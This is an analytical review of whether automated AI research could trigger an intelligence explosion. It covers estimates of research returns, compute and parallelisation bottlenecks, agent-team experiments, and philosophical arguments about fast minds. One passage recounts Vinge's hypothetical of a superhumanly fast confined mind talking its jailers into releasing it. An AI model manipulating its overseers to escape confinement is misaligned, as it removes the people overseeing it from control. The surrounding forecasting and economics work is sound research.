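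They argue that each breakthrough draws researchers away from the alternatives that the next one would need. The narrowing itself is fairly well supported. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of pairs of papers and also finds that computer science has become less diverse, while physics and mathematics have not. But in that analysis the decline is almost a straight line that starts well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. A steady decline fits a long drift towards machine learning better than a sudden break caused by the Transformer. (Scientists in other fields who use AI tools also seem to concentrate on fewer topics.)

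The evidence that this narrowing reflects exhaustion is much weaker. Counting nouns is a crude way to count ideas. If one general method replaces twenty specialised ones, their names drop out of use and the count falls, even though researchers can now do more. Lu and colleagues describe each of the three AI breakthroughs as more capable than the last, so the field was advancing quickly while its attention narrowed. They also accept that concentrating on a successful approach can be efficient. They worry about what comes after it, and concede that nobody can yet predict the next breakthrough from publication data.

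### Disruption and the difficulty of discovery

The disruption index does not include research effort. A field's average score could fall because each discovery takes more work, or because scientists divide the same discoveries among more papers. No one can therefore calculate β from the index.

A low score doesn't mean slow or unimportant progress either. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 method for calculating electronic structure won a Nobel Prize but scores −0.22, because people who used it kept citing the theorems behind it. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced rival models, scores 0.62. In computing, the average patent's score fell by about 80% between 1980 and 2010, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years. As long as an approach gives good results, engineers have little reason to abandon it, and their patents will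 look consolidating.

Park and colleagues doubt that the decline means the easy discoveries have run out. They argue that fields would probably exhaust their easy discoveries at different times, whereas the scores fell in a similar way in nearly every field. They blame scientists' growing reliance on a narrow set of familiar work, and think researchers may be able to reverse the trend by spending less time writing and more time reading. But the similarity between fields has another possible explanation, which weakens their argument, because missing references and longer reference lists would also have lowered scores in many fields at once.

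## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

The case studies could treat research effort as something that companies and governments choose, because a better strain of corn does not increase the number of plant breeders. If AI systems do AI research, however, better software would let the same computers run more or better AI researchers, so progress would itself increase research effort. Progress would accelerate if the automated workforce grew faster than new ideas became harder to find.

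### When research produces researchers

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software and that the stock of computers stays fixed. Let A measure how much research the software can get out of those computers. If A doubles, the same machines can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort S is proportional to A, or S = k·A. Putting this into the growth equation gives

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · (k·A)^λ = c · A^(λ−β)

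where c is a constant equal to α·k^λ. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress fades, and if the two are equal, it continues at a steady rate. In terms of the returns to research, r = λ/β, the threshold is 1.

In the following example, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of A | Time taken if r = 0.5 (β = 2) | Time taken if r = 2 (β = 0.5) |
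|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 24 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 48 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 96 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 192 months | 3 months |
| All five | 31 years | 2.8 years |

If r stayed at 2, the doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 3.4 years. No real technology could do this, so r must eventually fall.

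Research productivity declines in both columns. When r is 2, each doubling of A lowers it by 29%, and after five doublings it is down by 82%. But by then 32 times as many researchers are at work, so progress is 5.7 times as fast as at the start. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows that β is above 0, but progress fades only if β is above λ, so this evidence does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

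Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same point with a toy model. An AI system writes one research paper a month. After two months, it has written the two papers needed to double its efficiency, so the same computer can run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The second doubling takes more work than the first in both cases, but progress slows only if the work more than doubles.

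The case studies give an r of about 5 for computer chips and about a third for the American economy. With λ at 1, if AI software behaved like chip density, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before. If it behaved like American TFP, each doubling would take four times as long as the one before. These figures are only illustrations, because they count all research spending, including equipment. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r is lower when only the supply of researchers grows.

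### Definitions of r and A

All the sources put the threshold at 1, but their definitions of r differ. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the group's 2024 paper, defines r as λ/β. Chan and colleagues use the same definition and count only research labour as effort. The Forethought essay with the toy model defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. This equals λ/β if research effort has been growing at a steady rate.

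A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), calculates r by multiplying λ/β by the share of research progress that comes from thinking rather than computing power for experiments. It sets this share at one half, so its r of 1.2 corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces the single r with two. One describes how fast AI systems become cheaper to run on the research tasks they can already do, and the other describes how fast they take over the remaining tasks. Both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

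It is also unclear what A should measure. The derivation works best if A measures how efficiently AI models run, because halving the computing power that each AI researcher needs doubles the number of researchers. Most estimates instead use training efficiency, which is based on the computing power needed to produce a model of a given quality. Better training efficiency gives a developer a more capable model rather than more copies of the old one. To fit this into the equation, Chan and colleagues assume that the gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

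Tadepalli objects to treating the quality and quantity of researchers as interchangeable. In the standard model, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of weaker researchers can replace a very good one, a gain in capability may matter far more than the model implies.

### Epoch AI's estimates

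Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Whenever developers update the program, they estimate how much stronger it has become. Epoch AI converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. The resulting estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold, but the true value could be above it.

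For each of four other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years. It measured effort by counting the people who published relevant papers. It then estimated r by Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values and updating on that one rate. One data point is not enough to check whether the growth equation fits a field, so Epoch AI gives the chess estimate more weight.

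In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates with Epoch AI. They again based the estimates on counts of authors, and they added language models. Tadepalli uses their results, as do Chan and colleagues.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Computer vision, 2024 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Computer vision, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
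| Language models, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |

The 2024 medians for the other fields were 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The 2025 interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

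Chan and colleagues used the 2025 figures to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Their averages across the three fields were 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, provided that r stayed constant and nothing else held research back.

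A λ of 1.40 is implausible, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers overnight would multiply the rate of progress by 2.6. Duplicated work should keep the increase below a factor of two. A single growth rate can help to estimate the ratio of λ to β but is little help in estimating either one separately, and the speed of the acceleration depends on both. With the same r but Forethought's λ of 0.6, the tenfold increase would take about three years.

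### Forethought's median of 1.2

Forethought's second paper begins with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for computer vision and adjusts it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable (doubles r) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run (multiplies r by 1.45) | 4 |
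| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger machines on which to find new algorithms (multiplies r by 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns would worsen by 2030 as software approached its limits | 1.2 |

The fourth adjustment has the clearest empirical basis. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train image-recognition systems halved every nine months. OpenAI measured progress towards one fixed level of performance, which should exclude algorithms that help only on larger machines, and found a halving time of 16 months. Forethought's doubling for capability is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the estimate of r would be about 0.6, and without the adjustment for later improvements it would be about 0.8, so the conclusion that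 r is above 1 depends on both upward adjustments.

To allow for uncertainty, Forethought set a range from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6, and gave equal probability to equal percentage steps within it. About 58% of that distribution lies above 1, so Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that progress will accelerate after full automation. This estimate follows directly from the chosen range and is not additional evidence.

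Forethought also gives a probability of about 60% that full automation would pack at least three years of AI progress into one year. This estimate depends less on r than one might expect, because the model assumes that automation initially makes software progress about eight times faster. Software recently doubled every three months, so it would then double about every 11 days. At that pace, three years of overall progress, which the model equates with six years of software progress, would take nine months without any further acceleration. At the median values of r and λ, each doubling initially takes about 97% as long as the last, so the acceleration is slight.

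Progress could still be rapid for a while if r were below 1. In an example from the first Forethought essay, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when full automation begins. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

In Tadepalli's model, people continue to do some of the research, but their share shrinks as AI improves. If AI systems became cheaper to run but took over no new tasks, the tasks left to people would limit the pace of research. If they took over new tasks but became no cheaper, a fixed stock of computers would have to spread its work across more tasks. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the lower of two returns, those to research on reducing running costs and those to research on automating tasks.

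Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies and gets 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, the central estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software.

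Estimating the share of research AI can automate from the length of tasks it can handle requires a further assumption about how work is distributed between short and long tasks. In Tadepalli's central case, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work still left to people. That figure comes from only 15 test tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. Real research projects can take months, so the capability estimate is less certain than its high central value suggests.

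Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more informative about which return matters, since the return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of them. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress also affected the outcome more than all the other inputs combined.

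### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model to a given level of performance. A later Epoch AI newsletter article collects estimates for language models, with central values from threefold to 20-fold a year and much wider uncertainty ranges. The article's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Existing estimates of r for language models are based on threefold. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, replacing threefold with tenfold would roughly double it, from 1.89 to about 4.

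Some of these estimates come from picking a level of performance and tracking how much computing power successive models needed to reach it. Few models are close enough in performance to compare, so the results can be absurd. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth as much computing power in training. At that pace, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. Other estimates come from fitting a statistical model to all the data, usually assuming that every company's software is equally good at any given time. That assumption is false, and Whitfill has argued that correcting it could lower one of the best-known estimates of the rate of progress by up to a factor of nine. Neither method captures much of the progress from later stages of training, because companies publish little about the computing power those stages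 use.

It is also unclear what the improvement consists of. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, it should be about a million times as efficient to train. Yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI's article offers two explanations.

The first is better data. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they select the text carefully and add text generated by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3% as much computing power to train. Such comparisons make the smaller model look more efficient than it is, because they leave out the computing power used to train the larger one.

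The second explanation is that a few algorithms become more valuable as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training older and newer designs at different scales. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. They extrapolated the trend to the largest training runs and estimated a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose value depends on scale accounted for all but a factor of about 2.6. The main ones were the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

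If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries came from using a couple of old ones on ever larger machines. The derivation of r assumes that computing power stops growing, which would end those gains. Tadepalli's four sources on efficiency show how much this matters, because dividing each source's estimate by the same growth in staff gives very different values of r.

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | r |
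|---|---|---|
| Cost of running openly available models at a fixed science-test score, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models, 2012–23 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image-recognition systems | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–23 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The Tadepalli estimate of 1.07 is a weighted average that gives half the weight to running costs and a sixth to each of the other three. The last row is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments of at most about 10^18 operations to runs 100,000 times larger, and they did not test improvements in data. Epoch AI's article notes that models improved over the previous year although training runs grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Researchers with a fixed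 stock of computers might also find improvements that nobody had much reason to look for while computing power was growing quickly. Even so, the article concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is less likely than earlier estimates of r implied.

### Counting the research behind the progress

Errors in measuring research effort are just as serious. Counting the authors in one field leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique from image recognition. Counting every AI researcher includes many people whose work has nothing to do with language models. Chan and colleagues point out that either choice distorts r if the people left out, or wrongly included, grew in number at a different rate from the rest.

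The choice of how to measure research input can move r to either side of the threshold. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 relies on staff numbers at leading companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. These numbers include people who don't do research. They also rise when researchers move from universities to companies, even though the world's research effort hasn't grown. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that rate would raise r to about 4.4. If computing power for experiments also counts as an input, r falls to 0.8.

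The two datasets also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while the data on running costs cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r only if both rates have been steady for some time, which is not a safe assumption when AI companies have been expanding so abruptly.

### From gradual growth to a sudden surge

Economists developed the growth equation for research workforces that grew by a few percent a year, but full automation would expand the workforce far more suddenly. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer, which today employs thousands of people, already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least two million expert researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's models. The equation sets no upper limit on the speed of progress, so it implies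 that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress at once. In practice, some problems have to be solved in order, and experiments take time and computing power however many researchers there are.

The estimates of r also describe the recent past, when AI software may have been unusually easy to improve. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches the best that any algorithm could achieve on a given computer. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings between the first fully automated systems and that limit, and progress then begins to slow. Forethought puts the limit between a million-fold and a 10-quadrillion-fold improvement, and says the estimate involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

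## Limits to speeding up research by adding AI researchers

Millions of AI researchers might speed up progress less than the growth equation implies, because compute for experiments could be scarce and some steps have to happen in sequence.

### Compute for experiments

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Applied to AI research, it is

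speed of progress = [w · K^ρ + (1 − w) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or artificial. Both equal 1 at today's levels.
- w is the weight on compute.
- ρ (rho) governs how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If it is below 0, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

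The elasticity of substitution itself is 1/(1 − ρ), so complements have an elasticity below 1.

If compute stays fixed, the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2, the speed of progress is [0.5 + 0.5 · L^(−0.2)]^(−5). As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the speed rises towards 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's, and adding researchers cannot push it beyond that. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives this cap as about 30-fold.

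| ρ | Speed-up with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The cap also depends on the weights. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. With that weight on compute, a ρ of −0.2 caps the speed-up at less than eightfold.

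Once a laboratory reached the cap, its effective research effort could no longer rise, but ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow. With ρ below 0 and compute fixed, progress can therefore accelerate indefinitely only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

When ρ is exactly 0, there is no cap, but r still has to be multiplied by labour's share of research. Forethought used a share of one half in its estimate of 1.2. If the share is one third, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63. The estimate of about 4, based on tenfold annual software progress, would drop to 1.3, which is still above the threshold.

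### How easily labour replaces compute

Epoch AI first made the argument about caps using an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps between about twofold and 100-fold. However, manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate, based on data from AI companies, of how easily compute and labour can replace each other in research. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compares research compute per employee with the wage relative to the price of compute. If labour and compute replace each other easily, a company should shift heavily towards whichever gets cheaper. The elasticity of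 substitution is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in the relative wage.

They did this twice, once with raw compute as the input and once with the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. They calculated that number by dividing research compute by training compute.

| Data used | Elasticity, raw compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
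|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The raw-compute version makes labour and compute good substitutes, so there would be no cap. The other makes them almost perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve next to nothing without more experiments. (An elasticity can't be negative in this model, but the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

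The two versions disagree because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as training runs grew. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. They could have done so because compute was a cheap substitute for staff, or because they needed experiments that were becoming more expensive.

Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks agree with the main results, but in the last row of the table, the elasticity for raw compute is slightly below 1. With equal weights, that would cap the speed-up at about 300-fold.

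The data are too weak to establish which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would do no harm. If it changed, the error could badly distort the second version, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. That version is also hard to reconcile with the companies' hiring. If experiments and researchers were perfect complements and the number of experiments was constant, the companies would have had no reason to hire, yet OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2022 to 2024.

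### Reasons to expect a looser limit

Forethought thinks ρ in AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automation could raise that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses invent ways of working that make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might make these changes in days or weeks.

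Researchers can also save compute by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping unpromising ones early. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could object that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't increase their number because they improve the largest models just as much. Forethought replies that the world's capacity for such experiments shrank over the past decade, as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow. This is good evidence that researchers and compute are not near-perfect complements, but weaker evidence against a ρ of −0.2, because rapid growth in research staff could have hidden a moderate shortage of experiments.

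Forethought's argument from the caps themselves is less persuasive. Forethought considers a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, and infers that ρ must be above about −0.2. But this inference relies on a judgement about what unlimited research labour could achieve, which is the quantity in dispute.

Forethought says that values between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the speed-ups in the first table already differ threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold, so the value matters earlier. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

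Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the existing evidence on substitution between labour and compute inconclusive and propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. AI labour would make the experiment cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

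### Steps that have to happen in sequence

More compute would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a team trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, the factory would not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps people or machines divide research, do it simultaneously and combine the results.

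In Trammell's model, either the amount of research effort or the available parallelization technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer. A simplified version replaces S in the growth equation with the smaller of S and P, where P is the number of researchers who can usefully work at once:

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · min(S, P)^λ

What happens after full automation depends on how fast P rises as technology improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

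1. P rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers. It then never holds them back, and the usual conclusions stand.
2. P rises more slowly than the number of researchers but fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of ideas. Progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
3. P rises only fast enough to offset that difficulty. Automation may bring faster growth, but the growth rate then stops increasing.

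The earlier example, with λ = 1, β = 0.5 and r = 2, shows how much this matters if P is already the scarcer of the two.

| Change in P with each doubling of A | Time for the next doubling of A, relative to the last |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 71% |
| Rises 1.7-fold | 84% |
| Rises 1.4-fold | 100% |
| Stays the same | 141% |

All four rows have the same r, so an estimate of r above 1 can't settle whether progress will accelerate. An estimate below 1 is more informative, because progress then fades even if P never becomes a constraint. Trammell thinks parallelization technology usually kept up with the number of researchers in the past, when that number grew slowly. If so, historical data contain little information about what happens when the technology can't keep up.

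AI research has two sources of delay that could make P matter. The first is that some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs but do not shorten each run the way faster chips would. This limit is partly mathematical. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) cites results in complexity theory showing that only some problems can be divided efficiently into parallel parts. The second is that researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. AI systems may find this easier than people do, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects this to produce a large but finite one-time gain.

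A minimum time for each round of improvement would change the shape of an intelligence explosion, but the explosion could still be fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path in which growth accelerates while machines take over from people, then holds steady at a very high rate set by how fast machines can complete a round, and slows only as software approaches its absolute limits.

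### Experiments with growing numbers of agents

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents start to duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger the group can get before that happens. The period needs to be fixed because progress also slows over time as the problem gets harder.

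Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave up to 100 agents running the fairly small model Qwen3.8-27B 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including mathematical proofs and code for graphics chips. An automatic scorer picked the best result. When the agents worked independently, 50 of them achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. Such diminishing returns are expected if scores follow a normal distribution, because the best of 100 attempts then lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9.

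Collaboration helped the agents, but only up to a certain team size. Wang and colleagues tested large teams, whose members shared notes on a forum, on four tasks. On each one, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100, by 8% to 30%. The ten small teams also beat 100 independent agents on ten of the 12 tasks. How many agents were useful therefore depended on how they were organised, as Trammell's model implies.

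Other results depend heavily on the task. In *Agensh* (2026), agents had six hours to reproduce pandoc, an existing document converter. The version written by one agent passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents thus added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 after that. Rebuilding a known program is probably easier to divide among agents than research is. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) includes a task closer to the one Trammell suggests, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Four parallel agents did no better than one on this task, but they did do better on the other three.

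The benefit of adding AI researchers seems to be limited more by the diversity of their ideas than by the cost of coordinating them. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent that directed the others accounted for only 1% to 2% of the model costs. *Athanor* (2026), which describes agents that carry out AI training research from start to finish, identifies diversity of ideas as the clearest limit. Trammell similarly argues that copies of one model share its biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Assigning different roles may help. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with shared experience and specialised roles wrote code that ran in 2% to 28% less time than code from agents exploring independently.

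*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the group of OpenAI agents that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, was much larger, with about 10,000 working at once. Without a comparison with smaller groups, we can't tell how much the last 9,000 agents contributed. These experiments also don't measure how quickly P rises as AI improves, which is what separates Trammell's three cases.

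### Greater ability counted as more copies

Most of these models count a better AI researcher as several ordinary ones, the assumption that Tadepalli questions. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

The conversion from ability to staff numbers can be defended even if no number of ordinary researchers could replace a genius, because it assumes only that each further gain in ability helps as much as the last. Suppose that a small gain in ability speeds up research 1.5-fold, as much as doubling the staff would. Ten such gains would then make research about 58 times as fast. The model treats this as a 1,024-fold increase in staff, even though 1,024 ordinary researchers might never achieve that speedup.

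Nobody knows whether each gain in AI researchers' intelligence would speed up research more or less than the last. Gains might help less as researchers approach the best possible choice of experiments, or more, because a mind unlike any before it could easily make many discoveries that everyone else had missed. Studies of past research can't rule out the second possibility, since they measure how hard ideas were for human researchers to find.

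The evidence covers a narrow range of ability. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was sixfold. With λ at 0.6, the same speedup in the model would take about 20 times the staff. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, using more agents sometimes made up for lower ability. On a task that involved formalising a mathematical proof, 100 independent Qwen agents scored at most 19 out of 100. Five agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol reached 48, but eight teams of ten Qwen agents reached 52 at the same cost. The stronger model did better on four of the eight tasks compared this way.

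Tadepalli's own model does not fully avoid the conversion, because it still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. An AI system's superhuman skill at choosing research directions would therefore count only as a more efficient way of choosing them. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by such skill.

If greater ability can't be converted into copies, the limits on adding researchers matter less. The CES cap is proportional to K, so researchers who learned ten times as much from each experiment would raise a 32-fold cap to 320-fold. They might also need fewer rounds of testing, although each training run would take as long as before. An r below 1, estimated from the number of researchers, would no longer rule out acceleration. However, the intelligence of AI systems might not grow at an accelerating rate even if r were above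 1. Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would lower r if progress were measured by intelligence.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the conversion by asking directly how much research speeds up when models improve. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Judging from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency improves threefold a year. If it improves tenfold, as in one estimate they list, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the current figure would already exceed.

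## Philosophical arguments about faster minds and self-improvement

Economic models of AI research count a more intelligent researcher as several ordinary ones, or as one who works faster. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether speed can substitute for intelligence, and about whether machines that design their own successors would keep getting more intelligent. These arguments rely mostly on thought experiments and short calculations, but nearly all of them depend on at least one testable factual claim.

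### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered whether people could keep a superhuman machine confined. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and so fits a year of thought into about half a minute of their time. Such a prisoner would probably talk them into opening the door. Vinge called this kind of mind "weakly superhuman", and suggested that a strongly superhuman mind would be more than a human mind running faster. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

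Vernor Vinge did not intend his example of a sped-up dog's mind as an objection to superintelligent machines. He thought most speculation about them pictured only the weak kind, a human-level mind running faster, and that the strong kind, a qualitatively better mind, was a better guide to the future. He allowed that a dog's mind might do better if it were cleverly rewired before being sped up.

Walsh turned the image into an argument against an intelligence explosion. Silicon works much faster than neurons, but he wrote that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. He quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust" that solves every problem. Walsh accepted that faster computers had helped AI by letting it learn more quickly and from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and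 he doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them.

The argument has these steps:

1. A dog cannot play chess.
2. A faster dog would go through the same mental steps in less time.
3. The dog fails at chess because of how its brain works, not because it runs out of time.
4. So a faster dog could not play chess either.
5. Computers are like the dog: when they fail at a task, more speed would not help.
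6. So faster computers will not, by speed alone, be more intelligent.

Step 2 only explains what "faster" means. The claims about why dogs fail at chess and why computers fail at other tasks are empirical, and the claim about computers is much less certain.

### Speed, quality and reach

Chalmers and Hutter both define a speed explosion separately from an intelligence explosion, but their definitions don't determine what a faster machine could do.

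Bostrom's speed superintelligence starts from a human mind. *Superintelligence 5* distinguishes a mind's "direct reach", the tasks it can do as it is, from its "indirect reach", which includes what it could do by first building a better mind. A very fast dog could not build a better mind, so its failure at chess reveals little about what a fast human researcher would achieve.

In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers argued that faster and more numerous minds might be nearly enough to produce superhuman intelligence, even if human thinking were already close to the best possible. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That is about 158 million times as fast. Chalmers thought the gap between this being and a person would be at least as large as the gap between a person and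 a dog. But the example leaves out the factories that produced the project's uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking would not have sped up to the same degree.

Chalmers agreed with Hutter that speed is hard to distinguish from intelligence. He suggested distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms, which is easier, and then stipulating which improvements count as gains in intelligence.

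### Yampolskiy's comparison with Walsh

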